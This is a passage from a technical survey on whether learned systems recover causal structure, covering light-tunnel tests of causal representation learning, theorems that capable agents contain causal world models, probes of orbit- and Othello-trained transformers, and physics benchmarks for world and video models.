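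The theorems do not cover learning the effects of actions. The planning result assumes the planner already has the correct probabilities for how each action changes the state. Even if an encoder recovers the state perfectly, a model trained on its codes could still learn the wrong effects, as happened with the logged lamp switch when a hidden coin drove both lamp and buzzer. Klindt and colleagues suggest treating actions as interventions on the hidden variables, which would connect their work to theorems like that of Buchholz and colleagues, but they leave this to future research.

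### A test with known causes

Researchers usually test these methods on synthetic data that they generate to match their own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical device, a light tunnel of a type introduced in *The Causal Chambers* (2024). The tunnel has a coloured light source at one end, two rotating polarising filters, several light sensors and a camera. Its five causal variables are the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two filters. A computer sets all five, so their true values are known.

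The computer can also make the settings depend on one another in any way. Gamella and colleagues chose dependencies that satisfied each method's assumptions, so their experiment tests how well the methods work with a real mixing function, not whether real causes follow the assumed rules. The mixing function is fairly simple. Pixel brightness is roughly proportional to the light settings until the camera overexposes, and the filters dim the light according to the angle between them. A network trained with the correct answers could read all five settings from a photograph, so the photographs contain the information needed to recover them.

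The researchers tested one method from each family: the contrastive method of Buchholz and colleagues, the several-views method of Yao, Xu and colleagues, and *CITRIS*. They also ran each method on data from a noise-free simulator of the tunnel. The contrastive method received 60,000 images, 10,000 from the undisturbed system and 10,000 from interventions on each of the five settings. The table shows averages over five random starts.

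| Method and measure | Perfect score | Real data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation with the true settings | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| *CITRIS*: variance in each setting explained by the matching part of the code | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| *CITRIS*: highest variance explained by a part that should not match | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

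On the real images, the contrastive method also produced very different causal graphs from different random starts. Gamella and colleagues attribute its failure to noise. The light source flickers about 2,000 times a second and the camera adds its own errors, so identical settings do not give identical images. The theorem can handle noise that is simply added to each image, but in the tunnel the filters also change the noise's strength. The method also has to detect each intervention's effect on the hidden variables, and the researchers suggest that noise may make this too hard.

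The simulated score of 0.891 also needs some caution. An encoder that stores 2Z₁ + Z₂ and Z₁ + 2Z₂ has failed to separate the two variables. Yet if they had equal variance, it would score 0.894 when they were independent and 0.99 when their correlation was 0.9. Yao, Huang and colleagues criticise the standard scores for this reason. In one simulation, they deliberately mixed two other variables into a good representation of a confounder. The mixture still explained 94% of the confounder's variance, but adjusting for it gave a more biased estimate of a treatment's effect. They propose testing instead whether a code carries any information about the other variables once the intended variable is known. This test is stricter, but it requires measurements of the true variables.

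In its one success, the several-views method consistently recovered the three colours from the photographs and a set of sensors that respond only to the light source. It did so even though those sensors violate the theorem's assumption that different settings give different readings. The method failed on a task that looks easier. A sensor attached to each filter reports the filter's angle almost exactly, so the angle is the only variable that the sensor and the photograph share. Only the sensor's encoder learned the angle. Gamella and colleagues guess that a filter's angle is hard to extract from a photograph without labels, whereas red, green and blue are already in separate channels of the image. The results on simulated data were about as bad, so noise alone does not explain the failure.

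*CITRIS* failed on both kinds of data, for reasons that remain unclear. The researchers left out a step from the original work that used the true variables to choose among trained models, because nobody would have those variables in a real application. This was reasonable, but it made the test harder than the one *CITRIS* originally passed.

These failures are consistent with the theorems, which describe the best possible fit to unlimited data when the assumptions hold. A method could fail in the tunnel because an assumption was false, there was too little data, or training did not find the best fit. For the contrastive method, the difference in results between real and simulated images suggests that the assumption about the mixing function was false. For the other two methods, the researchers could not tell which explanations applied. A simple bug is less likely because they searched widely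 over training settings, ran preliminary checks on synthetic data like that in the original papers, and had help from the creators of the contrastive and several-views methods. But they could not rule out that a different network design would have worked.

Gamella and colleagues stress that their test is informative only when a method fails it. A method that cannot recover the five known settings of the tunnel, a simple device, will probably struggle with a hospital scan or a street scene. But one that passes might still fail on such images, because the tunnel's mixing function is simple and the relations between its causes are artificial.

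### Later work with the tunnel

Several studies use the tunnel for different problems, mostly with the relevant variables already measured. *CDFM* (2026) infers a causal graph from such measurements. *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets* (2026) does so without information about which light setting each intervention changed. *Identifying Causal Effects Using a Single Proxy Variable* (2026) estimates an effect when the only record of a confounder is one noisy measurement. Its method was nearly as accurate as adjusting for the confounder itself, but it relied on an extra experiment to characterize the measurement error. *CIDER-FM* (2026) predicts a light sensor's reading without access to the filter angles, using the dataset that Gamella and colleagues released. Good results on these tasks are not evidence that a method can find the causal variables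 in the photographs.

*CausalVerse* (2025) tests the recovery of hidden variables in simulated images and videos with 3 to 129 such variables. *Causality meets reality*, an article from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, reports that methods based on several views or contrastive learning recovered blocks of variables in these scenes, but recovered single variables only when the conditions those methods require held. When the researchers corrupted the labels showing which setting each image came from, recovery became much worse.

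## Does successful behaviour guarantee a correct causal model?

Researchers could check the codes from the light tunnel because a computer had set the true causes. Usually nobody knows the true causes, so people judge a learned system by its results. But an *agent*, a system that chooses actions to reach a goal, can get perfect results with the wrong causal model.

Suppose an agent sees whether the lamp is on and then bets on whether the buzzer will sound. A correct bet on a sound earns 3 points and a correct bet on silence earns 2, so betting on a sound is better whenever its probability is above 0.4. In ordinary rounds, the best policy for both type-A and type-B boxes is to bet on a sound when the lamp is on and on silence when it is off. But if someone holds the lamp off in a type-B box, the buzzer still sounds half the time, so a bet on a sound earns 1.5 points on average and a bet on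 silence earns 1. An agent that treats the box as type A will bet on silence.

Researchers have long disagreed about whether capable agents need a model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can emerge without one, because an agent can keep observing the world directly. People often cite a 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby as proof that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem shows only that some best controller follows a fixed rule, which could be as trivial as always taking the same action.

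### Success under many changes

Richens and Everitt proved the stronger result that if an agent keeps choosing well after a large enough range of changes to its environment, it must have learned an approximately correct causal model of that environment. They measure how well it chooses by its *regret*, the best possible policy's average payoff minus the agent's own. The agent that bets on silence in the type-B box has a regret of 0.5 points per round.

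The theorem has these main assumptions:

- The agent's choice does not affect the variables that determine its payoff. A bet on the buzzer qualifies, but pressing a switch to make the buzzer sound does not.
- No single policy is best in every possible environment.
- Whoever reconstructs the model knows the payoff rule and the list of variables, which must include every common cause. The agent need not observe them all.
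- The agent receives a description of each change.
- The agent's regret stays low under every *local intervention* and every random mixture of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as holding the lamp on or swapping "on" and "off".

Under these conditions, a perfect agent's choices almost always determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that affects the payoff. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a dial that changes how much the payoff varies but not its average. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the reconstructed probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missing from the graph. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to choose well after any such change, for any payoff that depends on the same variables.

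The theorem applies however the agent was built or trained. Earlier theory established what an agent needs to know if it relies only on causal assumptions, but left open whether a neural network could succeed some other way. Richens and Everitt show that no agent can succeed across all these changes without containing the same information as a causal model.

### Reading the model from the agent's choices

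The proof uses the point at which a change in circumstances makes the agent switch choices. Suppose an experimenter wants to know p, the probability of a sound when someone forces the lamp on. The agent cannot see the box, but it is told that with probability q someone will force the lamp on and leave the buzzer alone, and that otherwise someone will force the buzzer to stay silent. The chance of a sound is then q × p. A perfect agent bets on silence when q is small and switches to betting on a sound when q × p reaches 0.4, so p is 0.4 divided by the value of q at the switch.

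The switch comes at q = 0.5 for a type-A box, which gives p = 0.8, and at q = 0.8 for a type-B box, which gives p = 0.5. A similar series of questions with the lamp forced off gives 0.2 for type A and 0.5 for type B. The lamp therefore affects the buzzer in the type-A box but not in the type-B box, and the experimenter has found this out without looking at the lamp or the buzzer. The full proof starts with the variables that directly determine the payoff and works backwards through their causes.

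An imperfect agent's switching point gives a less precise estimate of p. If its regret can be up to 0.2 points, it might switch anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55 for a type-A box, so the inferred p could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.89. That range is narrow enough to rule out type B, but too wide to detect a much weaker effect.

Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables, one of which affected the other. They simulated an agent that chose at random whenever the worse option was within its permitted regret. With a permitted regret of 30% of the difference in average payoff between the two options, the procedure still found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The method therefore tolerates errors, but the agents were simulated to satisfy the regret limit, so the result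 is not evidence about how trained systems behave.

The theorem implies that the limits on passive data also apply to agents. If a training method guaranteed low regret under all these changes, someone could recover the causal model from the trained agent, so the training data and the method's assumptions must have been enough to identify that model. Passive rounds from the box do not identify that model, so no method can use them alone to produce an agent that is guaranteed to bet well when someone holds the lamp off.

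### Success at many goals

Most robots violate the first assumption, because their actions change the things that determine their success. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that act on their environment. The agent has to reach many different goals in the same environment, rather than handle changes to it.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and every state can eventually be reached from every other. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has failure rate δ up to depth n if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance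 of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The theorem says that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an agent operates the switch of a type-A box, where turning the lamp on produces a sound with probability 0.8. If the agent has a failure rate of 20% on goals up to depth 201, the error bound for the estimate of this probability is √(0.32/160), or about 0.045. The estimate must therefore be between 0.755 and 0.845, which rules out the 0.5 of a type-B box. Halving the error bound requires goals about four times as deep.

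The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If turning the lamp on also trips a fuse once in a thousand rounds, the same agent's error bound is 0.0035, more than three times the probability of a trip. The agent could meet the theorem's conditions even if its choices implied that the fuse never trips.

### The recovery algorithm and its test

To recover a probability, the algorithm gives the agent a series of either-or goals. For the type-A box, the agent can either start by turning the lamp on and then get at most k sounds in 100 tries, or start by turning it off and then get more than k sounds in 100 tries. The opening move takes one step and each try takes two, which gives the depth of 201. The experimenter only needs to see the opening move, because it reveals the agent's choice.

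The experimenter raises k until the agent changes its opening move. A perfect agent chooses "more than k" up to k = 79 and "at most k" from k = 80, because 80 is the median number of sounds. The algorithm subtracts a half from the k at which the agent switches and divides by the number of tries, which gives an estimate of 0.795. An agent with a failure rate of 20% must switch at 80 or 81, so the estimate here is much more accurate than the bound guarantees. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole table of probabilities.

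Zhu remarks that even a policy for choosing actions can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world, and this algorithm makes that idea precise.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random exploration. The table gives the average error in the recovered probabilities.

| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
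|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the algorithm still worked well on average. Deeper goals helped only up to a point, probably because the agents' knowledge was imperfect. With 10,000 steps, an agent tries each action in each state about 100 times, so the frequencies it observes are usually off by a few percentage points.

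In this test, the researchers built each agent with an explicit model, estimated from its experience, which the agent used to choose its actions. The test shows that the algorithm can recover this model from the agent's choices alone. It doesn't show that an agent trained without an explicit model acquires one, a claim that only the theorem supports so far.

### Random choices and hidden states

The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent never randomises and always sees the full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises may choose each side of an either-or goal some of the time. If its failure rate is below one half, it must still favour the better side whenever the gap between the two sides is large enough. The experimenter therefore looks for the point at which the agent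 switches from favouring one side to favouring the other. At a failure rate of one half, the agent could flip a fair coin for every goal, and the experimenter would learn nothing from its choices. For the type-A box with 100 tries and a failure rate of 20%, the error bound rises from 0.045 to 0.073.

For agents that do not randomise, Cifuentes shows that much simpler goals are enough. Suppose an agent must choose between getting one silent round and getting several sounds in a row. A perfect agent with a type-A box prefers seven sounds in a row (probability 0.21) to one silent round (0.20), but prefers one silent round to eight sounds in a row (0.17). From those two choices alone, we can infer that the probability of a sound is between 0.797 and 0.812.

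The extension to hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that after the opening move, the agent can do no better than act at random. This is enough because it will eventually make all the required tries, and there is no deadline. The agent only has to get the opening move right, and that move depends on the probability that the algorithm is trying to recover.

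The goals, however, refer to the true states, so the agent can reach one without any sign that it has. To learn such goals, it would probably need feedback from something that can see those states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred only to what the agent observes, an agent could be perfect without knowing the underlying world. A penalty for taking too long might also make the theorem false.

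### What a successful agent need not know

An agent whose goals concern only the next step needs no such model. It has to know which action is best, but not how good any action is. Turning the lamp on is the best way to get a sound in the next round whether the chances with the lamp on and off are 0.8 and 0.2 or 0.51 and 0.49. In a type-B box, turning the lamp on is as good as any other action. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect agent of this kind place no limit on any of the probabilities. Longer goals are informative because the agent must weigh different numbers of successes and failures against each other.

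Even a perfect table of probabilities leaves some causal questions open. Suppose an agent can only start a round or wait, and each state records whether the lamp and the buzzer are on. Types A and B differ in whether the lamp affects the buzzer, but each possible result of a round has the same probability in both. The same policy is therefore best for every goal, and no amount of success can show whether the lamp affects the buzzer. The recovered model covers only the interventions that the agent can carry out itself, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if somebody else held the lamp off.

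Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than reaching new goals in a familiar one. The 2024 theorem recovers the arrow between lamp and buzzer, but only because it requires the agent to choose well when somebody forces the lamp on or off. The theorem covers only variables that affect the payoff, so an agent that bets on the buzzer could be completely wrong about what makes the box warm.

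### Whether the agent uses the model

Both theorems are about what someone could infer from an agent's choices, which may not match how the agent works inside. A lookup table listing the best choice for every change or goal would satisfy them, although Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would not count one as a world model. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. They add that the activations of a capable enough network must also encode the model, because the activations determine the policy.

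Another possible objection is that the agent in the 2024 theorem receives an exact description of every change, whereas a real agent has to infer changes from what it sees. Richens and Everitt reply that the description only makes the task easier, so an agent that adapts without one must know at least as much. That is a good answer for agents that do adapt, but it gives no reason to expect that many real agents will.

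The recovered model can also be false. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that pursues its goals competently according to its own model, which may be wrong. The same algorithm then recovers that model, errors included. An experimenter who sees the agent's choices, but not whether they succeed, cannot tell this case from the original one.

### What behaviour in one environment reveals

Both theorems require success over a very wide range of changes or goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, ask what an observer can infer from a system's behaviour in a single environment about what it would do after a change. They assume that the system chooses what is best according to some causal model, and that this model is right about the effect of every decision in that environment.

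In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and 40% of patients have healthy blood pressure. The researchers then imagine using the AI for patients who also take a second drug that always makes blood pressure healthy. They give two models that agree on everything observed before this change. The table shows the success rates that follow from the models' equations.

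| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model would choose treatment 1 for the new patients, and a system with the second would choose treatment 0. The observer cannot tell which model it has, because the system's record so far is the same either way.

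Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition under which the observer can rule out a decision, based on the same reasoning as the natural bounds. Suppose 90% of the original patients already had healthy blood pressure. Of all patients, 80% had both healthy blood pressure and a good outcome with treatment 1, compared with 30% with treatment 0. If the second drug made everyone's blood pressure healthy, treatment 1 would succeed in at least 80% of patients. Treatment 0 would succeed in at most 40%, even if it helped all of the remaining 10%. Treatment 1 is therefore better in every model that fits the record, so the observer can be sure that the system will not choose treatment 0. In general, the observer is more likely to be able to make a prediction when the new conditions were already common in the old environment.

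Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system's model represents its decisions as fair or harmful. Common definitions of harm depend on counterfactuals about individuals, which even experiments often do not determine.

The 2025 paper on behaviour is consistent with the two recovery theorems, because an observer who saw the medical AI choose well with and without the second drug, and under every other relevant change, could tell the two models apart. How much an observer can learn from behaviour depends on how many different conditions they have seen it in.

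### Establishing that the agent succeeds

To apply either recovery theorem, someone must first establish that the agent succeeds, which can take as much work as studying the environment directly. Regret and failure rates compare the agent with the best possible policy. For the goal of getting more than 79 sounds in 100 tries, the best possible chance of success depends on the probability of a sound, which is what the algorithm is supposed to recover. Anyone who checks the agent by watching it make the 100 tries could estimate that probability by counting the sounds.

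The same is true of the bets. To measure regret when someone forces the lamp on, an examiner has to observe how often the buzzer then sounds. An agent that bets well under the changes tested so far may also bet badly under others. For example, it might bet perfectly whenever somebody changes the lamp but badly when somebody changes the hidden coin.

Recovering a causal model from an agent's behaviour is therefore most useful when there is some other reason to trust the agent's competence. For example, the agent may have a long record of success at tasks whose details nobody logged, or work in a system that people can no longer experiment on. Its answers to either-or goals would then provide causal hypotheses with little effort. These hypotheses would be as reliable as the assumption that the agent's competence extends to those goals, and an experimenter could test the most important ones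 directly.

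## Does accurate prediction show that a model has learned the mechanism?

It is easier to check a predictor's forecasts against what happens than to show that an agent succeeds at every goal, but a predictor can be accurate without having learned the mechanism. The astronomer Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions without knowing why they moved that way. Isaac Newton later derived the ellipses from gravity, a force that also explains the tides and the fall of objects on Earth.

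*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether networks that learn to predict sequences also learn the mechanism behind them, as physics did in moving from Kepler to Newton. Its method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a trained network generalises when it learns something new.

### The inductive bias probe

Many rules fit any small set of examples, so every learner must favour some over others. The rules it tends to arrive at are its *inductive bias*. A physicist who sees a few measurements of an unfamiliar quantity will probably guess that it depends on things like mass and distance. By the same reasoning, a network that has learned a world model should favour rules that depend on the states in that model.

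In the simplest test, a walker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and repeatedly moves left, moves right or stays put. The network sees only the list of moves and learns to predict the next one. The lists "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state. The probe then works as follows:

1. Give each position a random label, 0 or 1.
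2. Make a small dataset of 100 lists of moves, each with the label of its final position.
3. *Fine-tune* a copy of the network on this dataset, which means continuing its training on the new task.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other lists.
5. Repeat with new labels, starting from the original network each time, until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

The researchers then calculate two scores from pairs of lists, across all the copies. The first, *respecting state*, measures how often two lists that lead to the same state get the same prediction, and the second, *distinguishing state*, measures how often two lists that lead to different states get different predictions. Both are scaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are needed because a network that always predicts 0 respects state perfectly but distinguishes nothing.

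Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the network is given a list of moves and the state is the position of the pieces. The table shows some of the results. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can use the whole list at each step, while LSTM and Mamba-2 networks keep a running summary of it.

| Network | Walk: respects state | Walk: distinguishes state | Othello: respects state | Othello: distinguishes state |
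|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer with no training before the probe | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

On their original task, all the trained networks had a top-ranked move that was legal every time in the walk and more than 99% of the time in Othello. Yet training on 20 million Othello games did not raise the transformer's scores.

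The networks seem to have learned which moves are legal rather than the full board. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and telling them apart does little to improve move predictions. The transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for boards with different ones. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the board, its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the correct ones. Other researchers have decoded Othello boards from a network's activations, so the information may be present without guiding what the network learns next.

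Training can still be useful when a model's probe scores are low. After fine-tuning to report which colour had more pieces, the trained transformer was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for the untrained one. The tables from Vafa and colleagues suggest that networks with better probe scores did worse on tasks like this, although the paper says they did better. It combines the two scores into a ratio and reports only the size of the ratio's correlation with performance, not its sign. Recalculating from the tables gives the same sizes, but the correlation with accuracy is negative. One untrained network had by far the best ratio and did badly on all three tasks.

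### The orbit experiment

In the test closest to Kepler's and Newton's work, the researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a star to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in new solar systems. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

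The state here consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The probe showed that the network had little inductive bias towards this state. After fine-tuning, the network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the strength of the gravitational force between planet and star. By Newton's law, this is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. They described the network's predictions using *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. As a control, they gave the true states to a simple method that copies the answers from the most similar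 training examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions gave Newton's law in all five samples, so the training examples were good enough for a method that had the true states.

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its path hardly does, just as heavy and light objects fall equally fast in a vacuum. A network could therefore learn everything that the paths reveal and still lack one factor in the force formula. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two force measurements from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion of both bodies reveals the masses, but the resulting formula, m₁/exp(r), was still wrong.

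In a smaller test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) received an orbit and ten force values and had to predict the remaining ones. Most of their predictions were poor, although their training text must have included Newton's law many times. The prompt did not label the values as forces, and much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### Why a short memory favours forces

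Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to design choices. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins. The network had to learn a separate list of numbers for each bin, and at the start of training the lists for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training, the best linear readout of a coordinate from these numbers explained only 86% of its variance, and a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. When positions are represented this poorly, a network cannot easily calculate distances or the force that depends on them.

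Entering the coordinates as ordinary numbers avoids this problem but lets small errors grow when the network predicts many steps ahead, because each prediction becomes part of the input for the next. Eventually the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to correct errors. With the best noise level, ordinary coordinates gave more accurate predictions than bins for every amount of training data they tried.

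Even then, the network represented ellipses more precisely than forces. This depended on the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use. The table shows how much of the variance in each quantity a linear probe could explain.

| Context length | Forces | Size and shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 positions | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 positions | about 90% | 99.8% |

The reason for this pattern lies in the equation of motion. If Δ is the time between observations and a is the planet's acceleration, the next position is approximately

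r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + aΔ²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at constant speed. The last term corrects for gravity, using the acceleration, which is force divided by mass. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in 0.2 units of time, and its acceleration towards the sun is 1. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) next, but it reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference of 0.04 is the acceleration times the square of the time step, 1 × 0.2². A network given only two positions can easily continue the line, so it mainly has to learn the force.

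With 100 positions, fitting an ellipse works better. A few numbers describe the whole orbit, and each additional position helps estimate them more precisely. But continuing a line through two noisy positions multiplies their typical error by √5, or about 2.2. The network with the long context therefore predicted orbits more accurately than the one with the precise representation of forces.

Liu and colleagues, however, simplified the original problem by giving every orbit the same central mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position. In the original data the star's mass varied, and two positions are not enough to determine it, because they give the planet's velocity but not its acceleration. The reply therefore shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent forces, but not that the same changes would have fixed the original network. Its evidence also comes from linear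 probes, which show that a quantity is present in the network but not that the network uses it.

### Did fine-tuning erase the physics?

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the fine-tuning used to test the network damaged what it had learned. They repeated the orbit experiment, but left the network unchanged and trained a linear probe to read the force from its activations. On 50 test sets outside the range of the training data, the probe's readings correlated with the true force at 0.91, compared with 0.45 for a linear probe of the raw inputs. When they fine-tuned the whole network to predict the force, as Vafa and colleagues had done, the correlation fell to 0.05.

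Every star in their fine-tuning data had the same mass. They found that fine-tuning on this narrow range had weakened the network's representation of speed and distance, which the force depends on. Even the unchanged network's force readings were off by about 25% on average, and the formula that fitted them contained 1/r² plus a complicated leftover term.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested several networks that had failed to learn to predict a simulated supernova. Linear probes could not recover the gas's energy, with a typical error of about 140%. After full fine-tuning the error was 18%, but only because the fine-tuning itself had trained the network to predict the energy.

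These results weaken the conclusion that the orbit network had learned nothing about forces. But they don't make the network useful for new problems, because anyone who fine-tuned it in the same way would still get a nonsensical law of gravity.

### When nobody knows the right answer

The researchers in these studies already knew Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues needed it to define the states, and Internò and colleagues needed it to train their probe. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two positions because they knew the form of the equation of motion, and they acknowledge that a probe can find only what someone thinks to look for. A scientist studying an unfamiliar system would have no known law to guide these choices. If they had chosen the most accurate network, they would have picked the one that fitted ellipses.

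That network's account is correct for undisturbed orbits. Newton's law implies that they are ellipses, so the two accounts belong to the same equivalence class for this kind of data. Their predictions differ when something disturbs the planet. If a collision slowed it down, an ellipse fitted to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one, while a rule based on forces would work again after two new positions. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a model of the mechanism will generalise to such unfamiliar cases.

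For an unfamiliar system, the most direct test is to change something and compare the predicted effect with the real one. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* lists things that people mistake for evidence about interventions, including the likelihood a model assigns to passive recordings. It recommends testing models on actions that were not in their training data.

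### Changing one property of a simulated scene

Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *MultiEcho*, tested five released models in this way, one of them in three configurations. They simulated pairs of scenes that were identical except for one property, such as the stiffness of a spring, the strength of gravity or the rate at which heat spreads. Each model received a short video of both scenes, and the difference between its two forecasts was its predicted effect. The simulator supplied the true effect. The relative error is

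‖predicted effect − true effect‖ / ‖true effect‖

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a difference. A perfect model scores 0, and a model that predicts no effect at all scores 1. Across three kinds of scene and changes of every size tested, C-JEPA scored between 1.03 and 1.12 and LeWM between 0.97 and 1.06. On this measure, both did about as badly as a model that ignored the change.

A learned simulator can follow stable rules that are not those of physics. LeWM responded fairly regularly to changes in heat flow. Three of its responses could be used to predict the others with a relative error of 0.56 at the smallest changes, but its responses matched the true physical effect no better than a prediction of no effect.

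In another test, two objects had the same positions and velocities but different internal damping, which only their earlier motion revealed. A readout trained on the earlier video scored 0.82 at predicting how the damping would affect the objects' future. The same kind of readout trained on the models' outputs scored 0.34 for V-JEPA 2-AC and −0.07 for C-JEPA.

The large errors have more than one possible cause. LeWM was trained on data showing a simulated robot arm, so it had no opportunity to learn about heat. The video generator Cosmos had a relative error of 5.8 for the smallest changes in heat flow, but even a perfect forecast stored with the same image precision would have scored 1.3. Zhu and Zhang also say they did not test the strongest current systems.

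### Which physical properties a world model learns

In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained their own small models so they could control what each one had the chance to learn. In their simulated environment, POKEWORLD, a robot finger pushes objects that look identical but differ in mass, drag and stiffness.

A linear probe could recover stiffness from a model's internal state only if the model had learned to predict touch. The probe explained none of the variance in stiffness when the model received touch readings but predicted only encoded future images. It explained 43% when the model predicted touch without receiving it, and 50% when the model did both. A separate network trained to estimate stiffness from the raw sensor data explained 78%. Stiffness changes the peak force of a contact but hardly changes how the object then moves, so tracking stiffness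 would barely improve a model's image predictions.

Recordings from a real robot gave a similar result. A probe explained 88% of the variance in contact force when the model both received and predicted force. When the model received force but predicted only images, the probe did worse than guessing the average. A probe of an untrained network with the same inputs explained 91%, so training the model to predict only images made the force information harder to read.

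Tan and colleagues also measured whether the forecasts depended on each property as strongly as the real outcomes did. For drag, this test and the probe could give opposite results. A probe read the drag of gliding objects almost perfectly from one model, yet that model predicted that objects with more drag would glide further. Another model's predicted glides became shorter with drag at almost exactly the right rate, although the probe read drag less accurately from it.

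There was a similar gap for mass. Additional training targets raised the share of variance in mass that a probe could explain from 10% to 48%. But the predicted effect of a push depended on mass only 23% as strongly as it should have, and the overall error in that effect did not fall. Training the forecasting part of the model directly on the difference between the outcomes of two actions from the same starting point cut the relative squared error from 0.34 to 0.19. This training requires interventional data, which a simulator can easily supply.

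These models were small and the environment was two-dimensional, so larger models might keep more information without special training. Still, neither probe results nor accuracy on ordinary recordings predicted how well a model would forecast the effect of a new action. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend using new actions to test any model meant for control.

Agents can also do well despite a poor internal simulator. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested agents on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. For each agent, they compared the internal state its simulator predicted several steps ahead with the state the agent computed from its later observations. With camera images as input, the agents DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when these predictions were inaccurate after only a few steps.

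The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that had learned which actions and situations lead to high reward, and planned with its simulator alone. When it planned from images, its reward dropped sharply on two of the three tasks, so those parts had been making up for the simulator's errors. In a version trained on 30 tasks, the reward on a task did not correlate significantly with the simulator's accuracy. This is compatible with the theorems about capable agents, which concern what can be inferred from an agent's choices, not the accuracy of one component.

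### Do video models respect physics?

*Principia* (2026) notes that companies increasingly market video generators as world models. Tests from 2026 show that the best generators still often break physical laws:

- *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026) gave Sora 2 and Veo 3 scores of 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects, but 0.69 and 0.68 for physics.
- *PVBench* (2026) measured the motion of objects in videos from six models, including Seedance 2.5. Some of the models with the best picture quality ranked lower on physics, and all were weak on collisions, forces and changes in energy.
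- *PhyRubric* (2026) gave Seedance 2.5 an average score of 44% and Veo 3.1 a score of 36%. The best open model scored 15%.

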